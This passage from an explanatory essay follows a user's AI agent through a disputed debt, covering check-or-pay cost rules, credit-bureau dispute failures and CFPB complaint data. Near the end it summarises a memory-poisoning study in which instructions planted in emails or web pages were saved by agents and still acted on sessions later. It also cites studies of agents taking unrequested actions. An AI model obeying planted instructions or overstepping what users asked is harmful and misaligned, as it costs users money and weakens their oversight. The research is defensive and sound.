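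Ana's agent can't know q exactly, but it often only needs to know whether q is above the break-even point, which is c/(d × L). For the $1,840 debt, this is $20/(0.7 × $1,840), or about 1.6%, so the agent should run the check whether it puts the chance of an error at 3% or 30%. For the $12 charge, the break-even point is above 100%, so this check wouldn't be justified even if the agent were certain the charge was false. In that case, it should refuse to pay.

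A rough estimate is less helpful near the break-even point. In the FTC's study, about 0.7% of ordinary accounts needed a change. At that rate, checking an $1,840 payment on a loan Ana recognises would be worth about $9, which is less than the check's $20 cost. But a forged account number in an email could raise the chance of error far above 0.7%.

Asking the model how confident it is won't reliably give a better estimate. In the AMV-Guard experiments, raw confidence scores differed from the actual error rates by an average of about 32 percentage points. Training a separate estimator on past cases, using details such as the age and source of each memory, reduced the gap to about eight points. An agent company would need correctly labelled cases to train one, and it would mislabel false payments that nobody noticed.

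The value of d can be even harder to estimate because a fraudster can influence it. A call to the creditor might have a d of 0.7 if the agent looked up the number itself, but close to zero if the number came from a forged letter. Fetching the same record again is nearly free, so it can be worthwhile even when d is small. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of security for agents that make payments, recommends that stored information expire after a set time and that agents refresh it before high-value decisions.

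### Many small false charges

An attacker who knows the rule can stay below its threshold. If a fraudster sends Ana 100 false charges of $12, none of them justifies a $20 check, but together they cost her $1,200.

Ana's agent should therefore apply the rule to groups of related charges. Suppose the same new payee sends 24 charges of $12. They are probably all true or all false, so one check covers them all. The expected benefit is 24 × $0.84, or just over $20, which is enough to justify the check. If the agent waited until the 24th charge, Ana would already have paid $276, so it should also count future charges the payee is likely to send.

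A monthly limit on unchecked payments to new payees would restrict the damage even if a careful fraudster used a different name for each charge. With a $60 limit, Ana could lose at most five $12 charges a month before the agent had to ask her. Mao and colleagues note that spending limits usually allow large unauthorised payments if they are loose and block legitimate activity if they are tight. A monthly list of small new charges would be an easier safeguard, since Ana could look through 20 of them in a minute or two.

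Random checks would make the threshold harder to exploit. If the agent checked one in 20 small charges, checking would cost an average of $1 per charge. With a d of 0.7 and independent checks, the agent would have about a 97% chance of exposing at least one of 100 false charges. But if a fraudster charged a million people $12 each, each person's agent would see only one small payment. Only a bank or a company that could compare many users would be likely to notice.

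### Choosing a response

The rule can tell the agent that a check is worthwhile, but not which response to choose. Each of the main options also has a cost when the record turns out to be genuine:

| Response | What it can prevent | Cost if the record is genuine | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | A payment the user knows is wrong | An interruption | The user doesn't know, or approves without thinking |
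| Consult the original creditor | Payment of an invented debt or somebody else's | A call and perhaps days of waiting | The creditor's books are wrong, or don't show later payments to the collector |
| Delay | Payment before better evidence arrives | A late fee or a missed deadline | No new evidence arrives |
| Take a reversible action | A permanent loss | A little extra effort | Nobody notices the mistake in time to reverse it |
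| Keep access read-only | Payments by the agent itself | The user has to make every payment | The user follows false advice |

The time spent checking genuine records matters because most warnings are likely to be wrong. At the rates in the earlier base-rate example, about one in six warnings about debts in collection would be correct. If each warning led to a half-hour call to a creditor, Ana would spend about three hours on calls for every false debt her agent found. She would spend much less time if the agent first asked her a one-minute question and a call followed only when her answer left real doubt.

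### What a confirmation can catch

The most common safeguard is to ask the user to approve an action, but people often approve things they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. When the agent asked about every action, participants approved those seven 40.3% of the time. For example, 12 of 34 people approved $12 of travel insurance that they hadn't asked for.

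Participants took an average of 142 seconds to answer all 18 questions, or only about eight seconds each. When a model screened the actions first, participants answered only about ten questions but still approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions. Asking less often therefore didn't make people noticeably more careful in this short session.

Rules that users set in advance worked even less well. Participants in a third group set rules for actions such as spending money or deleting files, choosing whether the agent should always take them, never take them or ask first. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions when the agent asked. Yan recruited extra people for this group later, so assignment to it wasn't fully random. No real money was at stake in any group.

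A payment based on a false record would probably be harder to catch than Yan's unrequested actions, because it fits the user's request. Research on other kinds of work suggests the same. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident while missing errors that caused no visible failure. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they reviewed a detailed list of an agent's steps.

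Too many questions can also lead people to stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of questions per session. Another 31 involved requests that didn't explain what the action would do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identified asking only when the risk is high as one approach meant to offer both high security and few interruptions, but found no commercial product that used it.

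A better question would ask for something that only Ana knows. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) argues that an agent should find the few missing facts that would change its decision instead of asking about everything. "Did you ever visit this dental clinic?" meets that standard because her answer could determine whether the agent pays the debt or investigates it. "Approve payment of $1,840?" gives her nothing to compare with her own memory. In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues had agents weigh the expected benefit of each question against the effort it demanded from the user. Across four kinds of task, including flight booking and online shopping, this method did at least as well as the best manually tuned alternatives.

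If the agent needs Ana's approval, the request should state the payee, the amount, the source of the account number and whether she could get the money back. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing whether an action is recoverable and requiring stronger confirmation when it isn't. One participant refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach. So if Ana refuses to pay the collector by bank transfer, the agent should treat her refusal as applying to the debt and not try her card next.

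### Waiting and reversible steps

The rule compares checking with paying at once, but the agent could also hold the payment. With the assumed values, checking costs $20 and leaves an expected loss of about $55, because 30% of false debts pass the check, for a total of about $75. Holding the payment costs Ana something only if the debt is genuine, which has a 90% chance. Holding without checking is therefore better if leaving a genuine debt unpaid would cost her less than about $84. The AMV-Guard analysis similarly shows that when the available check is unreliable, skipping it and declining to act can be the best choice.

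Ana's mortgage application gives her good reason to investigate now, because a refusal could cost her far more than $84. Any delay should have a purpose and an end date. For example, the agent could wait for the original creditor's reply until a week before the application is due, then ask her to decide. For an ordinary bill, it could schedule the payment for the due date, to avoid a late fee if the bill is genuine, and check the account number before then.

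In the meantime, the agent can take steps that Ana could undo if the debt turned out to be false. It could set aside $1,840 in her savings, draft a message to the creditor and prepare two versions of her mortgage budget, one with the debt and one without. Before moving money between her accounts, the agent should check that she could still pay her other bills.

The agent could also have different powers for different records. Mao and colleagues distinguish agents that only give advice, agents that need approval for exceptions, agents that act within set policies and agents that act fully on their own. Ana's agent could pay her usual electricity bill automatically but only advise her about the $1,840 debt. Read-only access, which many banks already prefer for agents, would limit the agent to advice on every record, so Ana would have to make hundreds of ordinary payments herself.

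## How are false records corrected, and how does correction fail?

Suppose Ana's agent contacts the dental clinic where the $1,840 debt began. The clinic confirms that she paid her bill before it sold a batch of unpaid debts to the collector. Her agent now has a good reason not to pay, but the debt is still on her credit report, where the mortgage lender will see it. To remove it, Ana has to persuade companies whose own records list her as owing the money.

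### A US credit dispute, step by step

The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives Ana the right to an investigation. Its timetable appears in the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) describes how Equifax, which handles about 765,000 disputes a month, carried out such investigations. Equifax settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. Ana's dispute would go through these steps:

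1. Ana writes to the bureau, phones it or uses its website, and can attach evidence such as the clinic's receipt. The CFPB's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* advises people to contact the furnisher as well.
2. Within five business days, the bureau must notify the collector and pass on all the relevant information she supplied. Equifax does this through e-OSCAR, a system it owns jointly with three other bureaus. The message describes her claim with one or two numeric codes and sometimes a little text.
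3. The collector investigates and replies with a two-digit code, which tells the bureau that the record is accurate or that it should change or delete it.
4. The bureau must finish within 30 days of receiving the dispute. If Ana sends more relevant information during that time, it can take up to 15 days longer.
5. Within five business days of finishing, the bureau must send her the result and an updated report.

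If nobody can verify the debt, the bureau must delete or change it. If the collector verifies it, the debt stays on Ana's report, but she can add a short statement. The bureau must then note her dispute in later reports that include the debt. After a deletion, she can ask the bureau to notify lenders who received the false information in the past six months, or employers who received it in the past two years.

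The other parties have duties too, as the FTC's *Fair Credit Reporting Act Efforts to Promote Consumer Report Accuracy and Disputes* (2020) explains:

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Bureau | Use reasonable procedures to keep reports accurate, and consider the evidence that consumers submit |
| Furnisher | Report accurate information, keep written policies on accuracy and investigate disputes |
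| Lender that refuses credit because of a report | Tell the applicant, and explain how to get a free copy and dispute errors |

Ana doesn't have to prove that the debt is false, but the bureau can reject her dispute as frivolous if she gives it too little information to investigate. Her agent should send the receipt with the first letter, because sending it later could delay the result by 15 days while she waits for her mortgage.

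### Why the collector may confirm its own mistake

When the collector receives the dispute, it will probably look up Ana's account in its ledger, find $1,840 unpaid and reply that the record is accurate, even if the ledger is wrong. How much this check helps depends on where the error began:

| Where the error began | What the collector's check is likely to find | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|
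| Collector's ledger | The ledger agrees with the report | The clinic's receipt or payment records |
| Bureau's matching | The debtor's details may differ from Ana's | Moving the debt to the right person's file |
| Agent's tool | The bureau has no such debt to dispute | Repairing the tool and fetching the record again |
| Agent's memory | The bureau has no such debt to dispute | Correcting the saved note and everything based on it |

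A careful bureau could catch a mistake in the ledger by comparing the collector's reply with Ana's receipt. According to the CFPB, Equifax accepted the furnisher's answer without review in the vast majority of disputes, even when it had information contradicting it.

Evidence could also get lost before anyone compared it. People who filed disputes online had to choose from descriptions that covered less than a quarter of Equifax's internal codes. Equifax's staff didn't look at most uploaded documents, and the company generally accepted a document only if it showed the person's name, address and full account number. Ana's receipt could easily fail this test, because a dental clinic has no reason to print the collector's account number on it.

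Disputes can fail even when a consumer has unusually strong evidence. ProPublica reported in 2026 that Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, saw her credit score fall by roughly 85 points because of her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan. The loan's account manager confirmed that she wasn't responsible for it, but all three credit bureaus said they had verified that the debt was hers. When she sent the manager's letter with another dispute, TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it believed the request hadn't come from her. She sued the three bureaus in January. None of them commented on her case to ProPublica.

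Proper investigations take time, and bureaus have few people to do them. TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes in 2021, when people disputed 38 million items. If those workers had examined every item by hand, they would have had about half a minute for each one, assuming 250 eight-hour days a year. TransUnion told ProPublica that it has since added staff, but didn't say how many.

The CFPB has also sued Experian. According to the law firm Goodwin, the lawsuit alleges that Experian failed to notify furnishers of disputed information in more than 2 million cases and relied on their replies even when it had reason to doubt them. Experian denies the allegations, and the case was still open in early 2026.

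### What happens after a failed dispute

In 2015, the FTC reported on 121 people from its 2012 accuracy study who still had at least one unresolved dispute. By then, 37 of them (31%) accepted the disputed information as correct, while 84 still believed that at least some of it was wrong. Of those 84, 38 planned to continue their dispute, 42 planned to give up and four were undecided.

The FTC's follow-up doesn't establish how many of the 84 were right. The 37 who changed their minds show that people can dispute a true record in good faith, so Ana's agent should help her check her memory before she files. But if she later stops disputing a debt, the agent shouldn't assume she now accepts it, since half of those who still saw an error planned to give up.

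Equifax's policy was to presume that repeat disputes were frivolous if someone disputed the same item more than twice within 90 days, unless the later disputes contained new information. The CFPB found that Equifax had no adequate way to tell whether the person was repeating a bad claim or Equifax had failed to fix a real error. So before Ana files again, her agent should look for new evidence, such as a letter from the clinic that includes the collector's account number.

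The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to rectification, under which a company must correct inaccurate personal data without undue delay. The company normally has a month to respond. While it checks the data, the person can require it to stop using them for most purposes, whereas a US credit bureau can keep reporting a disputed debt. If the company corrects the data, it must tell everyone who received them, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The company makes the first decision about its own records, but the person can then complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

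### How a deleted debt comes back

A bureau can delete a false debt from Ana's file and then receive it again in the collector's next monthly batch. US law allows the bureau to put the debt back only if the collector certifies that the information is complete and accurate, and the bureau must then tell Ana within five business days. The certification adds little protection if the collector relies on the same false ledger.

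The FTC's follow-up found that negative information had reappeared in two cases, or about 1% of the people whose reports had changed after a dispute. This suggests that reappearance was uncommon, but two cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

Regulators have since found or alleged wider failures. The CFPB says in its case summary, *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, that Equifax failed to prevent deleted information from improperly returning. According to Compliance Alliance, which advises banks on regulation, the CFPB's lawsuit against Experian alleges that the company didn't compare new records with the ones it had deleted, so the same false account could return under a new furnisher's name. If the collector sold Ana's debt to another collector, she might have to dispute it again.

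Equifax agreed to improve how it reviews furnishers' replies, keeps deleted errors from returning and identifies repeat disputes, according to Goodwin's *CFPB resolves allegations of improper investigations of credit reporting errors* (2025). It had about a year to make many of these changes, so the findings in the CFPB's order may not describe how it handles disputes now.

### More corrections, but a lower rate of relief

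If the dispute fails, Ana can complain to the CFPB, which sends the complaint to the company and expects a final answer within 60 days. Complaints of all kinds rose from 1.66 million in 2023 to 3.19 million in 2024 and 6.64 million in 2025, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Credit or consumer reporting accounted for 88% of the 2025 total. These figures count complaints rather than people, so Ana would add four if she complained about the collector and all three bureaus.

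ProPublica examined how often the bureaus resolved complaints in the consumer's favour, usually by changing a credit report. Experian did so in nearly 20% of cases in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall in the summer of 2025 and had dropped by roughly half by October. Equifax showed no similar decline.

The CFPB presented a more favourable picture in June 2026. It said the three bureaus had closed 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025, and had reported making more updates and deletions to inaccurate records. Both findings can be true, because ProPublica reported each company's rate and the CFPB added up the cases. An invented example shows how the total can rise while two of three bureaus help a smaller share of people:

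| Bureau | Complaints, year 1 | Relief, year 1 | Complaints, year 2 | Relief, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 200 | 160 |
| B | 100 | 60 | 200 | 90 |
| C | 100 | 20 | 200 | 2 |
| Total | 300 | 160 | 600 | 252 |

In this example, the number of people who get relief rises by more than half, but the relief rate falls from 53% to 42%. The real figures followed a similar pattern. Complaints to the CFPB about the three bureaus rose from about 2.5 million in 2024 to 5.1 million in 2025, while the share that ended in relief fell from roughly 52% to 41%.

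ProPublica links the falling rates to the Trump administration's cuts to the CFPB, which froze investigations and dropped a lawsuit against TransUnion. Equifax had just agreed to a binding order, and its rate held up. This fits with bureaus correcting more when a regulator is watching. The bureaus instead say that many complaints are illegitimate, and TransUnion says it now sends poorly documented complaints from third parties to a different internal channel.

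Neither the relief rates nor the totals measure how many false records the bureaus corrected. The CFPB found that companies had been using different definitions of relief. A bureau can also grant relief by deleting a true debt, which raises the rate but makes credit reports less accurate.

### New barriers to complaining

In early February 2026, the CFPB added three warning pages to its complaint form. People must now confirm that they have already filed a dispute with the credit bureau and waited 45 days. If Ana waited 45 days and the credit bureau then took the full 60 to answer her complaint, the process would last 105 days, probably too long for her mortgage application.

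The CFPB made more changes to its complaint system on 24 June. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, ranks them among the most significant since the system opened in 2011. People who create an online account must now verify an email address and a mobile number, and anyone who files for somebody else must say so. The CFPB also gave companies clearer definitions of relief, which should make later figures easier to compare. It is considering whether to let bureaus return complaints from people who haven't disputed the record first.

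In August, the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing people's written accounts of their complaints, citing concerns that they were one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). Consumer advocates warned that the decision would make patterns of misconduct harder to see, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*. Ana's agent could have searched such accounts for other patients of the same clinic whom the collector was pursuing for bills they had already paid.

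The National Consumer Law Center (2026) objects that no law requires people to file a dispute before they complain to the CFPB, and that a dispute may not make sense for the many complaints that aren't about accuracy. In 2024, for example, 30% of credit reporting complaints concerned improper use of a report. The center also opposes the industry's proposal to limit complaints per phone number, partly because a victim of a mixed file or identity theft may need to complain about dozens of companies.

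Letting bureaus decide who has already filed a dispute could also block valid complaints. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90% of people complaining about errors or investigations said they had already raised the problem with the bureau. Equifax confirmed this in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian confirmed it at least as often as consumers reported it. Some consumers may have been wrong, but such different rates suggest that the bureaus keep or search their records differently. Ana's agent should therefore save a copy of her dispute, the delivery receipt and any tracking number.

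### Disputes against true debts

The CFPB and the bureaus have a problem with people abusing the complaint process. Credit repair firms charge people to challenge negative information in their credit reports, and some promise to remove accurate records. The CFPB also blames social media influencers and AI tools that act for consumers. In its annual report, it says language models and AI agents help bad actors "flood the system with duplicative and spurious submissions", but it doesn't estimate how many complaints they file.

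A dispute against a true debt can succeed because the bureau must delete or change what it can't verify, and a small creditor may have lost the contract or may miss the deadline to respond. The bureau can also delete the record within three business days without notifying the company that reported it. Even a temporary deletion could help a borrower hide a debt from a lender.

Nobody knows how common abuse is. The National Consumer Law Center points out that companies flagged only about 3% of credit reporting complaints in 2024 as possibly coming from unauthorised third parties. In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints of all kinds for suspected fraud and another 63,200 because of unauthorised third parties, together about 9% of the complaints the CFPB sent them. But a single bureau made more than 90% of the fraud returns. People often complain about several bureaus at once, so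 that bureau probably used a broader test for fraud than the others.

Attempts to stop abuse can also block honest people's complaints. In 2022, the CFPB criticised the bureaus for using "speculative criteria" to decide that a third party had sent a complaint. Goodwin describes software that rejects batches of complaints containing the same phrases, which is a problem for people who write theirs with ChatGPT. If thousands of people use the same agent, it may give them all nearly identical letters. Ana's agent should include details that apply only to her, such as the date she paid the clinic, and shouldn't hide its own involvement.

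Changing how easily a bureau deletes records only exchanges one kind of mistake for another. Suppose people dispute 500 false records and 500 true ones. An easy rule deletes 90% of the false records and 50% of the true ones, while a hard rule deletes 30% and 2%. Credit repair firms then raise the number of disputes against true records to 5,000. These rates are invented:

| Rule | Disputes against true records | False records deleted | False records kept | True records deleted |
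|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 450 | 50 | 250 |
| Easy | 5,000 | 450 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Hard | 500 | 150 | 350 | 10 |
| Hard | 5,000 | 150 | 350 | 100 |

After the flood of disputes, about 85% of the records deleted under the easy rule would be true. The hard rule would delete fewer true records but leave 350 false ones in place. To reduce both kinds of mistake, the bureau needs better evidence. For instance, it could ask the collector for the original bill and compare it with the clinic's payment records. This takes more work than exchanging codes, and a flood of disputes leaves less time for each one.

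Deleting true records can also hurt the people they describe. Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, told ProPublica that the bureaus had wrongly deleted his mortgage history and refused to restore it. He had been paying the mortgage for a decade, but lenders told him he didn't have enough years of credit to refinance.

### Why false entries persist in an agent's memory

After the bureau deletes the false debt from Ana's credit file, her agent might still have a note about it, a budget that includes it and a payment scheduled for next Friday.

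*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how long planted entries continue to affect an agent. The study used Nanobot, an open-source personal assistant that keeps two files between sessions. One holds its memory, which the software adds to the model's instructions in every session. The other lists tasks for the agent to do when a timer wakes it, by default every 30 minutes.

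The attacker put an instruction in something the agent would read, such as an email or a web page, and then did nothing more. If the agent saved the instruction, the researchers started five new sessions with an empty chat history and checked whether it acted on what it had saved. The tasks covered 12 everyday areas, including banking. These are the results for the 36 attacks on the memory file, as shares of all the attacks:

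| Model | Saved the planted entry | Acted on it in session 1 | Acted on it in session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| GLM-5 | 25.0% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.2% | 30.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7% | 44.4% | 41.7% |

The entries kept working because the file didn't change and the agent read it again in every new session. Qwen saved 28 of 30 planted timer tasks and still carried out 21 of them in the fifth session, with no user present.

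Xu and colleagues then told three of the models that they could inspect and edit the files and challenge anything suspicious. The agents saved fewer planted entries, but they made no voluntary corrections in the five later sessions. Labelling the files as untrusted also worked mainly by discouraging agents from saving the entries. A general warning to treat saved information with caution stopped every attack on Claude, but the success rate of memory attacks on Qwen rose from 52.8% to 72.2%.

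These rates probably overstate how often a planted memory would affect an agent in ordinary use, because the user's request in every later session was relevant to that memory. Nanobot also instructs the model to apply saved preferences without asking for confirmation. On another agent system, Hermes, the success rate of memory attacks on Qwen fell to 27.8%, but Qwen and all the other models tested there remained vulnerable. The planted entries were instructions, so a false statement about a debt might have a different effect. But it would stay in the file for the same reason, and the agent may have even less cause to suspect it.

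### What an agent's correction system needs

An agent company could learn from the credit disputes and this experiment, though applying the credit evidence to agents is an inference. Agents may not correct their own files, so ordinary software should find and update everything that depends on a false record.

To do this, the software needs a log of what each record influenced. It would have to create the log as the agent works, since a later summary may not mention its sources. Suppose the log links the $1,840 debt to these items:

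| What the debt influenced | Correction |
|---|---|
| A note that Ana owes $1,840 | Replace it with a dated correction that cites the clinic's receipt |
| A summary of her monthly debts | Recalculate it |
| A scheduled payment | Cancel it |
| Money set aside in her savings | Ask her whether to release it |
| A message to her mortgage broker | Send a correction once she approves it |
| A payment already made | Request a refund |

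Software can log every record in a language model's input when the model reaches a conclusion, but it can't see exactly which facts led to that conclusion. Some of the logged records won't have affected the result, so the agent will recheck more items than necessary. This takes some time, but it is safer than leaving a payment for a false debt in place because the debt was missing from the model's stated reasons for scheduling the payment.

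The software should also keep a record of the deletion. Otherwise, the agent could save the same debt again when it next read another bureau's report or an old email. The record should include the clinic's name, the original account number, the amount and the date, because a new collector would use a different company name. If a similar debt appears, the software should hold it and notify Ana, but not reject it automatically, since she might owe the clinic for a later visit. The software shouldn't restore the debt just because the same collector repeats its claim.

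An attacker could try to use the correction system too. A forged email might say that a bureau has deleted one of Ana's real debts, and her agent might then leave it out of her mortgage budget. The agent should therefore require at least as much evidence to remove a record as to add one.

When Ana and the collector disagree, her agent needs a way to appeal to someone else, such as the clinic. If the agent keeps making the mistake, she should be able to reach a person at the company that runs it who can inspect the log and change the stored record, because a second model that reads the same memory might repeat the error. If she complains again, the company should check whether its first correction failed before dismissing the complaint.

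Until someone settles the disagreement, the agent can mark the debt as disputed, as US credit reports do. It should save each source's claim separately. In Ana's case, the clinic says she paid, while the bureau still reports that she owes $1,840.
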